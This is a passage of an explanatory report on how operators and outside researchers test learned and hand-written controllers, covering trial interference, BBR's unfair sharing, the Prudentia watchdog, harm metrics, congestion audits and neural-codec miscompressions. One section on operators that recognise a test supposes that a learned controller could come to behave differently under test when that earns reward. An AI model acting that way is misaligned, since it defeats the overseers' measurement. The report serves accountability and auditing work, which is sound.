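These trials can be subject to what statisticians call interference, because the people being compared may share capacity. If the learned controller takes capacity from the comparison group, that group's results get worse and the controller looks better by comparison.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten households share a 100-megabit-per-second line. Each household on the learned controller takes twice the share of a household on the old one, and wastes 1 megabit per second of the line's capacity on data that has to be resent.

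| Households on the learned controller | Speed with the learned controller | Speed with the old controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 10.0 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 9.0 | – |

A trial with five households in each group would find that the learned controller doubles speed, and so would a trial with one household. The operator therefore installs it everywhere, and every household's speed drops from 10 to 9.

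In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) distinguish three quantities that someone reporting on such a trial can confuse. Let T(p) be the average result for users with the new controller when a share p of users has it, and C(p) the average for everyone else.

- The difference within the trial is T(p) − C(p). With five households in each group, this is +6.3.
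- The effect of full rollout is T(1) − C(0), or 9 − 10 = −1.
- The spillover onto the comparison group is C(p) − C(0), or 6.3 − 10 = −3.7.

An ordinary user-level trial does not measure spillover, which matters most to anyone outside the favoured group. The operator can calculate the spillover only if it knows how the comparison group was doing before the trial.

Spang and colleagues produced nearly the same pattern in a laboratory, with ten programs sharing one link and each using one or two connections. In every mix, the programs with two connections ran twice as fast as those with one and did not retransmit a larger share of their data. When all ten used two, none ran faster than when all ten used one, and the share of data retransmitted was three times as high. Interference can also hide a good change. In every mixed trial, sending packets at an even pace seemed to halve a program's speed,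 but when all the programs did it, speed was unchanged and retransmission fell sharply. BBR looked far faster when one connection in ten used it and the rest used the older algorithm Cubic, but Cubic also looked far faster when one connection used it and the rest used BBR.

The effect also appears at full scale. During the pandemic, Netflix capped the bitrate of its videos to relieve congested networks. The cap was not learned, but a trial of a learned controller on the same links would face the same problem. Two 100-gigabit links between Netflix and one internet provider carried very similar traffic and were reliably busy in the evenings. Over five days and about 14 million viewing sessions, Netflix capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other.

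| Comparison | Change in average speed |
| --- | --- |
| Capped and uncapped sessions on the same link | −5% |
| Capped sessions on the mostly capped link and uncapped sessions on the other | +12% |
| Uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link and uncapped sessions on the other | +16% |

Capping relieved congestion for both the capped and uncapped sessions on the same link, but anyone looking at either link alone would have concluded that it slowed viewers down. Before the trial, the two links had matching speeds, though one had about 20% more interrupted sessions.

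Heat moves between rooms in a building much as traffic moves between streets. If a controller lets one office cool down in winter, the rooms next door lose heat through the wall and their radiators have to supply more. A trial that meters only the first office will overstate the saving because it leaves out this extra heating. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) examined published field trials of advanced heating and cooling control and found that 46 of them (57%) did not control a whole building. None of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat moving between rooms when reporting savings.

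### Choosing what to assign

The operator can reduce interference by assigning everyone who shares a resource to the same condition, or by switching everyone back and forth between conditions at the same time, but both methods make its estimates less precise.

| Design | What the operator assigns | When it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of users | A first launch, when the controller might do serious harm | Weekends and other changes can look like effects of the controller |
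| User-level trial | Single users, visits or calls | Users do not compete for anything, and the effect is small | Interference |
| Switchback trial | Periods of time in a region, building or link | Users share a resource, and effects fade quickly | Effects carry over from one period to the next |
| Whole-link or regional trial | Entire links, buildings or regions | Effects last too long for switching | Few units, often unlike each other |

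Most operators already stage their rollouts for safety, and Spang and colleagues suggest using data from those rollouts to look for interference. If the comparison group's results worsen as the new controller spreads, as they do in the household example, the controller is probably taking resources from that group. Whole-link trials are harder to arrange. Netflix had thousands of links, but only that one pair was suitable.

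Switchback trials need no matched pair, because each place serves as its own comparison. The Lyft matching test mentioned earlier was of this kind.

DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, ran a more recent experiment. Its controller decides every 20 seconds, for each shop or restaurant, how heavily the dispatch software should weigh fast delivery against giving one courier several orders. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, Wu, Hou and Xie (2026) divided the service into about 4,000 regions and, for two weeks, reassigned each region every two hours to the learned controller or a comparison group. The learned controller raised the share of combined orders by about half a percentage point and cut couriers' time per delivery by 1.3 seconds from roughly 19 minutes. Customers waited about a second longer on average,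 a difference that could easily have been chance.

Deliveries took almost 33 minutes on average. If orders arrive steadily, more than a quarter of those placed in a two-hour period are still undelivered when it ends, and their couriers are wherever the previous controller sent them. Wu and colleagues monitored this carryover but do not report its size.

Carryover can greatly shrink the measured effect. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) simulated a queue in which the true difference between two scheduling rules was 0.561. A switchback trial measured 0.262 with periods of 10 time units, 0.440 with periods of 50 and 0.499 with periods of 100. If the effect were a harm, an operator using 10-unit periods would have reported less than half of it.

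Longer periods mean there are fewer periods to compare. Two weeks hold 168 two-hour periods but only 14 one-day periods, and users in the same period share the same weather and news, so adding users does not make up for having fewer periods. For networks, Spang and colleagues suggest starting with one-day periods. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) used a ride-sharing company's past trials to choose the length. Compared with the company's fixed periods, periods of random length that were twice as long on average cut the mean squared error by 33%.

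### Keeping a permanent comparison group

A trial usually ends once the operator decides to launch, and after that nobody knows what the service would be like without the controller. To find out, the operator can keep a small random group, often called a holdout, on the fallback indefinitely.

The value of doing this depends on how often early results are misleading. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. Trials on these platforms typically last three days to three months. The specialists largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time, although its size often changes. In 200 Netflix trials, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

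That is fairly reassuring, but the specialists also say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Platforms stop obviously bad trials early and run long ones mainly for important changes, so the long trials on record are not a fair sample. The exceptions also tend to involve quality, which is where a proxy failure would occur. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality rules, such as those against clickbait. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years. An operator that judged the rules by activity after one month would have dropped them.

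If the controller is good, people in the holdout group get worse service. Engineers must also maintain two systems, though this helpfully keeps the fallback in regular use. *SQR* (2018), a guide to staged rollouts, says that most holdouts run for a long time and then end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them only where the operator has a clear question.

For a controller that affected people cannot observe, a group of users kept off it can show whether the service is still better with the controller than without it, but the group must be designed for that purpose. If it consists of 1% of users scattered across busy links, interference will distort the comparison. Interference led to the wrong result on Netflix's link with 5% of sessions left uncapped. A few whole links or regions would be better. The members should also stay the same, because slow effects cannot build up in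 people who rotate out every month. Since the controller keeps changing, the comparison measures the combined effect of every version so far, which may hide one bad update among several good ones.

### What a well-run trial can still miss

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the operator still chooses which outcomes to measure. DoorDash measured couriers' time and customers' waits, but Wu and colleagues do not report couriers' pay. Combining orders could raise or lower couriers' hourly earnings, depending on how DoorDash pays for combined trips, and the published results do not show which. In their impact statement, Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring couriers' workload and differences between regions.

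Bystanders are missing simply because the operator has no data about them. Khairy and colleagues measured Teams calls, not the film or game on the same household connection. Even the Netflix experiment, which was designed to detect interference, measured it only between Netflix sessions. Spang and colleagues define the effect of full rollout from the operator's viewpoint, so a change that helps all of an operator's traffic at the expense of other people's could still count as an improvement. An operator could partly fill the gap by recruiting volunteers who share a link with its users and measuring their connections too.

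An average can hide losses in small groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that DiDi's dispatcher, which alternated with the older method every three hours in five cities, raised drivers' income mainly in the larger cities, while income in the smallest markets was flat or slightly lower. The average was weighted by the number of ride requests, so those markets hardly affected it. Short trials can also miss people who seldom use a service, because the data exclude anyone who does not open the app in those two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

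A team whose bonus depends on the proxy has a reason to choose it as the trial's main outcome and to stop the trial when the results look good. The team may also report whichever of many outcomes improved. With 20 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, a controller that does nothing has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. One workshop participant described a subtler problem. If past trials show that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, a team could send everyone a notification every seventh day. This would raise day-7 activity, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity.

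### Records to demand

An outside reviewer cannot repeat the trial, but can check how the operator ran it. Puffer's documentation is a good model. Yan and colleagues published a flow diagram, in a format borrowed from medical trials, that accounts for every visit from assignment to analysis. They excluded more than half of the streams, nearly all because the viewer watched for less than four seconds. Excluding them could have hidden a serious fault, since a rule that starts video slowly would drive viewers away in those seconds. A reader can check for this by comparing the rules in the diagram, and the excluded share was between 56% and 57% for all five.

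The reviewer should ask for:

- a plan dated before the trial, with the main outcome, the length, the conditions for stopping early and the harms to look for
- what the operator assigned (users, periods, links or regions), how it did so at random, and what share received the learned controller
- a count of everyone assigned, excluded and lost in each group, with reasons
- results from a period when both groups had the same controller
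- the comparison group's results before the trial and at every stage of the rollout, which are needed to detect spillover
- every outcome recorded, with margins of error, broken down by region, connection speed and how often people use the service
- a log of changes to the controller, its guardrails and its fallback, and of other trials running at the same time
- a list of affected parties whose outcomes nobody measured
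- the name of whoever approved the launch, and whether that person's pay depends on the proxy

The underlying data should be available too, with personal details removed. Puffer published its data every week, without viewers' internet addresses, and its analysis software was open, so anyone could rerun the analysis.

Finally, the reviewer needs a list of all trials of the controller, including those the operator abandoned. Large platforms run at least 10,000 trials a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, so a request for all of them would overwhelm the reviewer. A request for every trial that involved one controller in the inventory is manageable, and makes it much harder for an operator to present only its one favourable result.

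## Measuring a controller's effects from outside

Researchers without an operator's cooperation cannot assign users at random or switch the controller off, but they can use the service themselves and measure what happens to other traffic alongside it. They have done this most thoroughly with internet traffic, because senders share links and anyone can set up a test connection.

Nearly all the congestion control algorithms in these tests are hand-written, including BBR, Cubic, Reno and NewReno. The results are not evidence that learned controllers such as Sage, whose worst cases came from a laboratory search, harm other people's traffic. But the tests would also work on learned controllers, because they depend only on how fast data arrives.

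### How BBR treated older traffic

Reno and Cubic speed up until a packet goes missing, then slow down. BBR, which Google released in 2016, instead estimates how fast the link can deliver its data and how long a round trip takes when no packets are waiting. It sends at the estimated speed, except during one round trip in eight, when it sends 25% faster. If the extra data gets through, the estimate rises. As a safety limit, BBR caps the data in transit at twice the estimated speed multiplied by the estimated round-trip time.

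In an early Google test, one BBR connection shared a link with one Cubic connection and took 40% of the capacity, less than an equal share. Other researchers then ran the same test with 16 Cubic connections. BBR still took 40%, which left each Cubic connection with under 4%, according to *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* (Philip, Seshan and colleagues). An equal split would have given all 17 connections 5.9%. Google's figure was accurate, but a test with one competitor could not show that BBR would still take 40% when more connections shared the link.

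Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues explained the fixed share in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (October 2019). Suppose a busy link delivers c packets per second and has a long, full queue of q packets. Let p be the older connections' combined share of both the link and the queue, so that BBR's share is 1 − p.

1. BBR estimates its speed as (1 − p)c.
2. About every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending so that it can measure the round trip without a queue. Its own packets drain away, but the older connections' pq packets stay. BBR measures a wait of pq/c seconds and treats it as the link's natural delay.
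3. The safety limit is twice the product of the two estimates, or 2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c = 2p(1 − p)q.
4. BBR pushes the other connections back until its own packets in the queue, (1 − p)q, reach that limit. Setting the two equal gives p = 1/2.

BBR therefore ends up with about half the link, and its pauses lower the average to around 40%. The number of older connections does not appear in the equations, so BBR takes as much from 16 of them as from one. As a check, Ware and colleagues doubled the safety limit, and BBR settled at 75%, the share the same algebra gives. Their full model predicted BBR's speed with a median error of 5% when it competed with Cubic and 8% when it competed with Reno.

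Researchers could read and alter BBR because its code is public. If BBR had been a secret neural network, outsiders could still have discovered its fixed share of link capacity by adding competing flows one at a time, but they would have struggled to explain it or predict when it would recur.

*BBR v2*, a March 2019 presentation by Google's own engineers (Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), listed low speeds for competing Reno and Cubic connections among BBR's faults before the model led to bad press. Philip and colleagues get this order slightly wrong when they credit Google with patching the problem quickly after the bad press. Outside experiments had been reporting unfair results since 2017, so outside measurement probably did prompt the change, even if the model came too late to do so.

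The first version of BBR largely ignored packet loss. The second responds to it, and a third followed in 2023. By 2025, all of Google's sites used the third version, according to *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). BBR is also moving toward publication as a specification of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. *BBR Congestion Control Draft* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) lists its intended status as experimental, and the IETF requires BBR to coexist better with Cubic before it can become a standard.

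*BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compares the best-known models with measurements of all three versions of BBR. The 2019 model still described the first version well, but none of the models correctly predicted how the third behaved. Outside findings about a controller should therefore include its version and the date, since they may not hold after a revision.

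### Prudentia

A service's effect on other services on the same link depends on how many connections it opens and when it requests data, as well as on its algorithm. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whole services in *Prudentia*, which describes a public watchdog of the same name that university researchers have run since 2022. The watchdog runs two real services on one link and measures how each performs.

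Two computers in the laboratory open the services in an ordinary Chrome browser. All the data passes through a switch that sets the link speed, queue length and delay. The link runs at either 50 megabits per second, a typical broadband speed worldwide, or 8, typical of the slowest tenth of countries. Each trial lasts ten minutes, and the first two and last two minutes are discarded. Every pair of services gets at least 10 trials, and up to 30 if the results vary. With 12 services, a full round takes about two weeks.

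Prudentia compares each service's speed with its max-min fair share, which is an equal split of the link, with any capacity one service can't use going to the others. Two large downloads on the 50-megabit link have a fair share of 25 megabits per second each. YouTube can use at most 13, so a download running beside it has a fair share of 37.

Services often shared bandwidth unequally, and the losing service got 72% of its fair share on average. The file-sharing service Mega reduced its competitors' share the most. On the 50-megabit link, services competing with Mega averaged 63% of their fair share, and a OneDrive download got 16%, or about 4 megabits per second instead of 25.

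Mega left Cubic and NewReno with 22–27% of their fair share, whereas five plain BBR connections left them with 80–90%. Mega also uses a version of BBR and opens five connections at once, so neither fact fully explains the result. Philip and colleagues think the cause is that Mega fetches a file in batches of five pieces and waits for all five before it requests more. Each new burst makes the competing download lose packets and slow down, and the download cannot recover before the next burst. Less than 85% of the link was in use, so some of the capacity the competing download gives up goes unused.

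YouTube also used the criticised first version of BBR, but it was among the services that least harmed competing traffic. On the 8-megabit link, most services competing with YouTube got more than their fair share, 117% on average, while YouTube usually got less than its own. Philip and colleagues suspect that the cause is YouTube's video-quality software, which avoids frequent changes in quality and has only a few levels to choose from. A rule banning or approving the first version of BBR would have treated YouTube and Mega alike, despite their different effects on competing services.

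YouTube's home page also loaded more slowly, taking about 21 seconds when it shared the slow link with Mega, compared with 8 seconds alone. In some video calls that shared a link with Mega or with a download using Cubic or NewReno, between 40% and 90% of packets arrived later than the recommended limit for conversation. These delays are a measured case of the neighbour's broken-up call in the film-streaming example.

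Microsoft Teams cut the video service Vimeo to 2.5 megabits per second on the 8-megabit link, even though Teams needs at most 2.6. Vimeo got about twice as much beside a large download. Philip and colleagues could not explain the drop and list Teams' algorithm as unknown. The tests show that an outsider can find a surprising effect without knowing what kind of algorithm caused it. They are not evidence about Microsoft's learned controller for Teams calls, because they took place in January 2024, before Microsoft described it.

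Some of the results depend heavily on the test conditions. When the researchers doubled the length of the queue, NewReno's share against Mega rose from 22% to over 92%. They also cannot extrapolate from one pair of services to another. Mega was unfair to NewReno, and NewReno was unfair to Vimeo, but Vimeo got its full share against Mega. All the tests used wired links at one location and only two services at a time. The researchers also don't know how often real households fill their links, which determines how many people the unfairness affects.

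### Measuring harm

A fair share describes an ideal that even the older algorithms rarely reach. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, proposed measuring what a newcomer does to existing traffic instead. For speed, or anything else where more is better:

harm = (performance alone − performance in competition) ÷ performance alone

In their example, Alice's video call runs at 15 megabits per second, then drops to 10 when a roommate starts a large download. The harm is (15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 0.33. For delay, where less is better, the harm is the difference divided by the worse value. If the delay rises from 40 milliseconds to 50, the harm is (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 0.2.

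Some harm is unavoidable on a shared link, so Ware and colleagues compare a new algorithm with those already in use. The new algorithm is acceptable if it harms Cubic traffic about as much as other Cubic traffic does, or less. If a Cubic download would have reduced Alice's call to 12 megabits per second, a harm of 0.2, a new algorithm that causes a harm of 0.33 fails the test.

The older measure, Jain's fairness index, cannot make this distinction. It is 0.61 whether the new connection takes 90% of the link or the old one does, although only the first case hurts anyone who did not choose the new algorithm.

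The harm measure has its own blind spot, which Ware and colleagues corrected in their 2026 paper by subtracting the harm that an equal split would have caused. They call the result relative harm. Applied to the two BBR tests above, the correction makes a large difference:

| | One Cubic connection | 16 Cubic connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of each without BBR | 100% | 6.25% |
| Share of each with BBR | 60% | 3.75% |
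| Harm | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Harm from an equal split | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Relative harm | −0.10 | 0.34 |

The two cases score equally badly on the uncorrected measure. With the correction, BBR leaves slightly more than a fair share when it has one competitor and clearly less than a fair share when it has 16.

The 2026 paper also uses relative harm to check Google's revisions. On slow links with short delays, where the first version of BBR did the most harm to Cubic, the third version did 81% less. On fast links with long delays, there was little improvement. The results also depended on the length of the test. When one Cubic connection shared a 200-megabit link with two connections using the third version, it averaged 22.7 megabits per second over the whole three minutes but only 4.2 once the speeds had settled. An equal share would have been 67. A tester who reported the three-minute average would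 have overstated the eventual speed of a long Cubic download more than fivefold.

To find bad cases without testing every combination, the researchers built HarmGen, which creates new test settings from the most harmful ones it has found so far. It resembles the search that exposed Sage's failures, but it looks for losses to other people's traffic instead of the controller's own. HarmGen found relative harm as high as 0.81 for BBR. With 300 experiments, nearly all of its 100 worst cases were more harmful than those from a random search of the same size. HarmGen must run a copy of the algorithm in a laboratory, so an outsider would have to adapt it to work through the live service, as Prudentia does, before using it to test a secret controller.

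*Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric* (Islam, Hiorth and colleagues, 2022) points out that measuring harm requires more experimental data than calculating a fairness index. The tester has to run each service alone as well as in competition. For some controllers, no such baseline exists. For example, nobody outside Lyft can measure how long riders would wait in a city without its matching software.

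### What counts as fair

Researchers disagree about how a controller should treat other traffic, so an operator accused of unfairness can usually find a definition of fairness that its controller meets.

Max-min fairness, the standard that Prudentia uses, divides a crowded link equally among those who can use their share. Proportional fairness accounts for use of the whole network, so a connection that crosses four links should get roughly a quarter of the speed of one that crosses a single link. Cubic is meant to achieve max-min fairness, while Reno comes closer to proportional fairness, so the two most common yardsticks for a new algorithm reflect different standards of fairness.

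Zapletal and Kuipers (2023), in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, argue against judging fairness by how speed is divided, because people care about when their downloads finish. They call a situation fair if no connection delays another unnecessarily. Suppose two downloads would each take 30 seconds alone. If they share the link equally, both finish after 60 seconds. If the first takes 75% of the link, it finishes after 40 seconds. By then the second has received 10 seconds' worth of its data, and it gets the remaining 20 seconds' worth at full speed, so it still finishes after 60 seconds, as it would have with an equal share.

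Equal shares can also cause needless delay. A web page that would load in one second takes two if it splits the link equally with a long download. If the page went first, it would load in one second and the download would still finish at the same time.

In Zapletal and Kuipers's experiments, unequal speeds did little damage when the slower connection could quickly use the capacity the faster one left behind. Connections using BBR could do this, but those using Reno often could not. Long queues did far more damage. With one large download on the link, some short transfers took up to 93 times as long as the ideal.

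The argument depends on the faster connection finishing. If that connection is a backup that runs all evening, the slower one waits all evening. The argument also does not suit a video call, which has no finishing time and gains nothing from getting the whole link after the conversation has broken down. Zapletal and Kuipers accept that video needs its own measures of quality.

*Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, by Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, objects to judging algorithms at all. It argues that a connection's speed should not depend on which algorithm the sender picked, and that during congestion the network itself should give more capacity to customers who pay more. In the paper's tests, routers that followed this rule kept shares of capacity stable whatever mix of Reno, Cubic and BBR the senders used. A learned controller would then gain little from sending aggressively.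 But the rule protects people in proportion to what they pay, and it requires network companies to change their equipment.

Harm is probably the most practical standard for holding an operator to account today, because the tester does not have to settle what an ideal network would look like. But it accepts whatever the existing algorithms do. If Cubic already ruins video calls, the standard allows a new controller to ruin them just as badly. Whichever standard a tester uses, publishing the speeds and delays behind the score lets someone with a different view of fairness recalculate it.

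### Congestion safety audits

An operator's engineers usually earn credit for making their own service faster, and nobody measures what a change does to other traffic. Philip, Seshan and colleagues propose congestion safety audits to correct this. They borrow the idea from computer security, where an auditor can check that a system's owner follows sound procedures, although the auditor cannot prove that the system is secure. The operator runs the tests, and the audit has three parts.

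1. The operator chooses a target, such as max-min fairness, and a minimum that would require an immediate fix if broken. For example, traffic using any of the five most common published algorithms might always get at least 25% of its fair share.
2. The operator tests against competing traffic as part of its normal software development, and documents the link speeds, regions and competing algorithms. It keeps the results, so that anyone who sees them can tell whether sharing is getting better or worse.
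3. The operator promises to repair any reproducible breach of the minimum within a stated time, such as 180 days.

Nobody currently has to carry out these audits. Philip and colleagues suggest that regulators, competitors, advocacy groups or standards bodies might want them, but are unsure whether regulators should get involved while the worst cases remain hypothetical. European regulators have intervened before, though, when they asked services to reduce their sending rates during the pandemic. A competitor might also use an audit, or the lack of one, in a lawsuit over lost business. A conscientious operator could use the records to defend itself against the charge that it took capacity on purpose.

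An audit cannot prove that a service will always share well, because links and competitors can combine in endless ways. It also cannot settle which definition of fairness is right. An operator that sets its own minimum may set it very low, and Philip and colleagues do not say what minimum or deadline would be acceptable. They would judge an operator more by whether it fixes a problem it knows about than by whether the problem occurs.

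By Bovens's definition, the audit provides an explanation but no forum to question it. Outside measurement could fill part of that gap. If Mega had promised competing traffic at least 25% of its max-min share, Prudentia's result of 16% for OneDrive would have been a reproducible breach and would have started the deadline for a repair. The audit and outside measurement also complement each other, because the operator can test each new version before release, while an outsider has no reason to choose easy tests.

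### How many measurements

Mega's effect is so large that a few trials reveal it. Small effects need far more data. To compare the average of two groups, such as homes measured before and after a controller changed, the number of measurements in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation ÷ change)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. Variation means the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average. If speeds vary by 20% and the tester wants to detect a 2% change, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/2)² = 1,568 measurements.

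| What the tester wants to detect | Measurements per group |
| --- | --- |
| A 10% change for everyone | 63 |
| A 2% change for everyone | 1,568 |
| A 2% change for 1% of people, whom the tester can pick out afterwards | 156,800 |
| A 2% change for 1% of people, whom the tester cannot pick out | 15,680,000 |

The third row is 100 times the second because only one in 100 people in a random sample belongs to the affected group. The tester might identify these people by their address or type of phone. If that is impossible, their 2% loss changes the overall average by only 0.02%, and the required sample grows by another factor of 100. No independent group is likely to collect nearly 16 million measurements before a change and the same number after it.

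Guessing in advance who might be affected greatly reduces the sample a tester needs. A tester who suspects that a controller serves one rural district badly can recruit only there, which brings the required sample size back to 1,568. Controlled conditions also help. Running both versions of a service one after the other on the same link cancels out much of the variation. If the difference within each pair of runs varies by only 5%, 49 pairs are enough to detect a 2% change.

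The formula assumes the measurements are independent, but a thousand readings from one house mostly describe that house. A larger sample also doesn't correct a biased comparison. If a storm slowed the whole network in the week the controller changed, more measurements would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of the storm and the controller.

### What outside probes can reach

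A probe is a test that an outsider runs by using the service, as Prudentia does. Probes work when the outsider can become, or recruit, someone the controller affects.

| Controller | What a probe can measure | What needs the operator or access to the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congestion control | Speed, delay and lost packets, alone and in competition | Why the controller chose its sending rate |
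| Video compression and streaming | Picture quality, freezing and time to start | The version that another controller would have sent |
| Ride and delivery matching | Quoted prices, waits and the offers that drivers receive | The matches that the software rejected |
| Mobile-cell energy saving | Speed and dropped calls, and which cells a phone can detect | The traffic forecast, and the limits on switching off |
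| Cooling | Noise at the fence, or the temperature in a public building | Energy and water use, settings, and temperatures near the equipment |
| Job scheduling | How long a customer's own jobs take | Wasted capacity and the treatment of other customers' jobs |

Video is one of the easier cases to measure. A tester can upload a clip, download the compressed version and compare the two, then repeat this with dark scenes, sport and slideshows to look for types of footage that look bad after compression.

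Delivery is harder to measure. Testers in several districts can ask for a quote at the same minute and compare the waits, but a quoted wait is the operator's own forecast. To check it, testers have to place real orders, which cost money and take couriers away from other customers. Couriers and drivers can also pool records of the offers they receive, which would show whether some of them consistently get worse trips.

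A phone can log the mobile network cells it detects. A cell that disappears from the log every night and returns in the morning has probably been in sleep mode. Volunteers could then compare nearby connection speeds during those hours with speeds when the cell is active, although the amount of traffic will also differ.

Outsiders can measure little of what cooling and scheduling controllers do. A neighbour with a sound meter can record a data centre's fans but cannot tell whether the controller is using more water to save electricity. An inspector needs the site's meters and the controller's logs to determine that. A cloud customer can time its own jobs but cannot see the machines that the scheduler left half empty.

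Even where probes work, they measure the whole service. To attribute an effect to the controller, the tester needs to see the effect change when the controller does. Prudentia found that Google Drive's speed against a competing BBR connection improved by 46% between 2022 and 2023. Google's engineers confirmed that they had introduced the third version of BBR there over the same period. Without that confirmation, the researchers would have known roughly when something changed, but not that it was the controller.

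### Operators that recognise a test

A probe is informative only if the controller treats it like any other user. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen models met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it on ordinary roads, where equipment on board measured one of them at up to 35 times the limit.

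The US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation describes how software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, it turned on the full emission controls. At other times it ran them at reduced strength. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed the software to do this, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

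An online service could recognise a test at least as easily. Prudentia always downloads the same 10-gigabyte file, plays the same short film and clears the browser's memory between trials, and its code is public. A service could be programmed to detect that pattern and share bandwidth fairly whenever it appeared. Most of the operators Philip and colleagues spoke to were surprised by the results, which suggests they had not been preparing for the tests.

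A service can also behave differently during a test without anyone intending to deceive. When the Prudentia researchers first ran video services on machines without a real monitor or a suitable graphics card, the services detected that the machines could not show the best picture and sent a lower-quality one. The tests would have understated how much capacity video normally takes. The team fixed this by using desktop computers with 4K screens. A learned controller might also come to behave differently in tests if its training data included many test sessions and doing so earned a higher reward. An inspector would not find a rule for this in the code, because nobody would have written one.

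The remedy is to measure in ordinary use, which is what worked on the cars. Volunteers can run the probes at home, on their own accounts, at irregular times and with files the operator has not seen before. A tester can also run a published test alongside an unannounced one and treat a persistent gap between them as a finding. Home measurements vary more than laboratory ones, so they need the larger samples calculated above.

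A gap of this kind shows that the service behaves differently under test, but outsiders still depend on the operator to explain why. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed its road results on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted to the software only after US regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Outside researchers had no power to withhold that approval.

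## Judging the evidence that people have been harmed

Prudentia measured real services taking capacity from one another, but the user who lost out was a laboratory computer, and nearly all the known algorithms were hand-written. Many reports of harm from automated systems have gaps like these, and readers tend to fill them in. They take a laboratory result for something that happened to people, or blame an algorithm for a manager's decision. Four questions help to avoid this:

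1. Did it happen in a deployed system or a laboratory? A laboratory result shows what can happen under conditions the researchers chose, which may be rare in practice.
2. Did anyone measure an effect on people? A wrong digit in a file harms nobody until somebody relies on it.
3. Was the cause a learned controller, a hand-written algorithm or a human decision? Retraining a controller will not undo a decision that a manager made.
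4. Who found it, and how? If the discovery took luck or unusual access, similar cases may well remain undiscovered.

### Pictures that change in compression

A neural codec compresses images with two neural networks. One turns the picture into a short string of numbers, and the other rebuilds a picture from them. Training minimises

distortion + λ × bitrate

where distortion is the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, and λ sets how much a smaller file is worth. A neural codec does not choose settings in a running system, so strictly it is a learned component and not a learned controller. The accountability problem is much the same, though, because training decides which details survive, and people who look at the picture cannot see what it has dropped.

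When the file is very small, the second network has to invent some of the detail. If the invented detail changes what the picture shows, the result is called a miscompression. In practice, researchers check whether someone would describe the copy in different words from the original. Hofer and Böhme (2026), in *When the Codec Hallucinates*, collected examples from four neural codecs. An 8 engraved on a camera lens became a 6, a crescent-moon tattoo became a full moon, and an arrow on a traffic light became a plain round light. In a photograph of Paris compressed to 0.17 bits per pixel, about a 140th of the usual uncompressed size, people on the grass disappeared. A neurally compressed picture usually looks clean, without the blocks and blur that let viewers see when a JPEG has been heavily compressed.

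Hofer and Böhme asked 115 people to compare original images with compressed copies in a laboratory. Participants imagined that a photo they had posted had gone viral and turned up in someone else's feed. Each saw 12 pairs. Six copies were miscompressed, three were JPEGs, two had gone through a neural codec without being miscompressed, and one was identical to the original as a check on attention. Anyone who spotted a difference then answered three questions about it on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly", which produced 1,131 ratings.

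| Question about the difference | Miscompressed copies (steps on the scale) | Effect size for miscompression | JPEG copies (steps on the scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could it lead to a misunderstanding? | +0.98 | 0.86 | −1.03 |
| Did someone edit the picture on purpose? | +0.99 | 0.78 | −1.11 |
| Is it an uncontrolled distortion, such as compression? | −0.71 | 0.64 | +0.79 |

Each figure in steps compares one kind of copy with all the others, after adjusting for differences between people and between scenes. The effect size is Cohen's d, the size of the shift divided by the remaining spread in ratings. By the usual convention, 0.86 is large and the other two are moderate.

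Participants saw the original beside the copy and read on the screen that the two were not identical. Someone who receives a photo normally has neither advantage. Even with this help, participants missed about 11% of the real differences. Fifteen per cent of those who saw the miscompressed Paris picture noticed nothing, and 36% missed a set of window shades that had changed from open to closed. The ratings therefore measure how risky a change looks to people who have already found it, and nobody in the study was misled by a picture.

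The study also cannot show how often miscompressions occur, because Hofer and Böhme chose the examples by hand. They describe miscompressions as rare and acknowledge that other scenes could have made the average effect much stronger or weaker. The participants were computer science students with a median age of 21, and 11% of them were unsure what "misunderstanding" meant.

The result about editing is probably the most useful for accountability. A person who has both versions will tend to suspect the sender or the photographer of tampering. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, the person has named an injury but blamed the wrong party, so the codec's operator receives no complaint. Hofer and Böhme suggest a "view-as-received" button, which would let senders check what recipients see.

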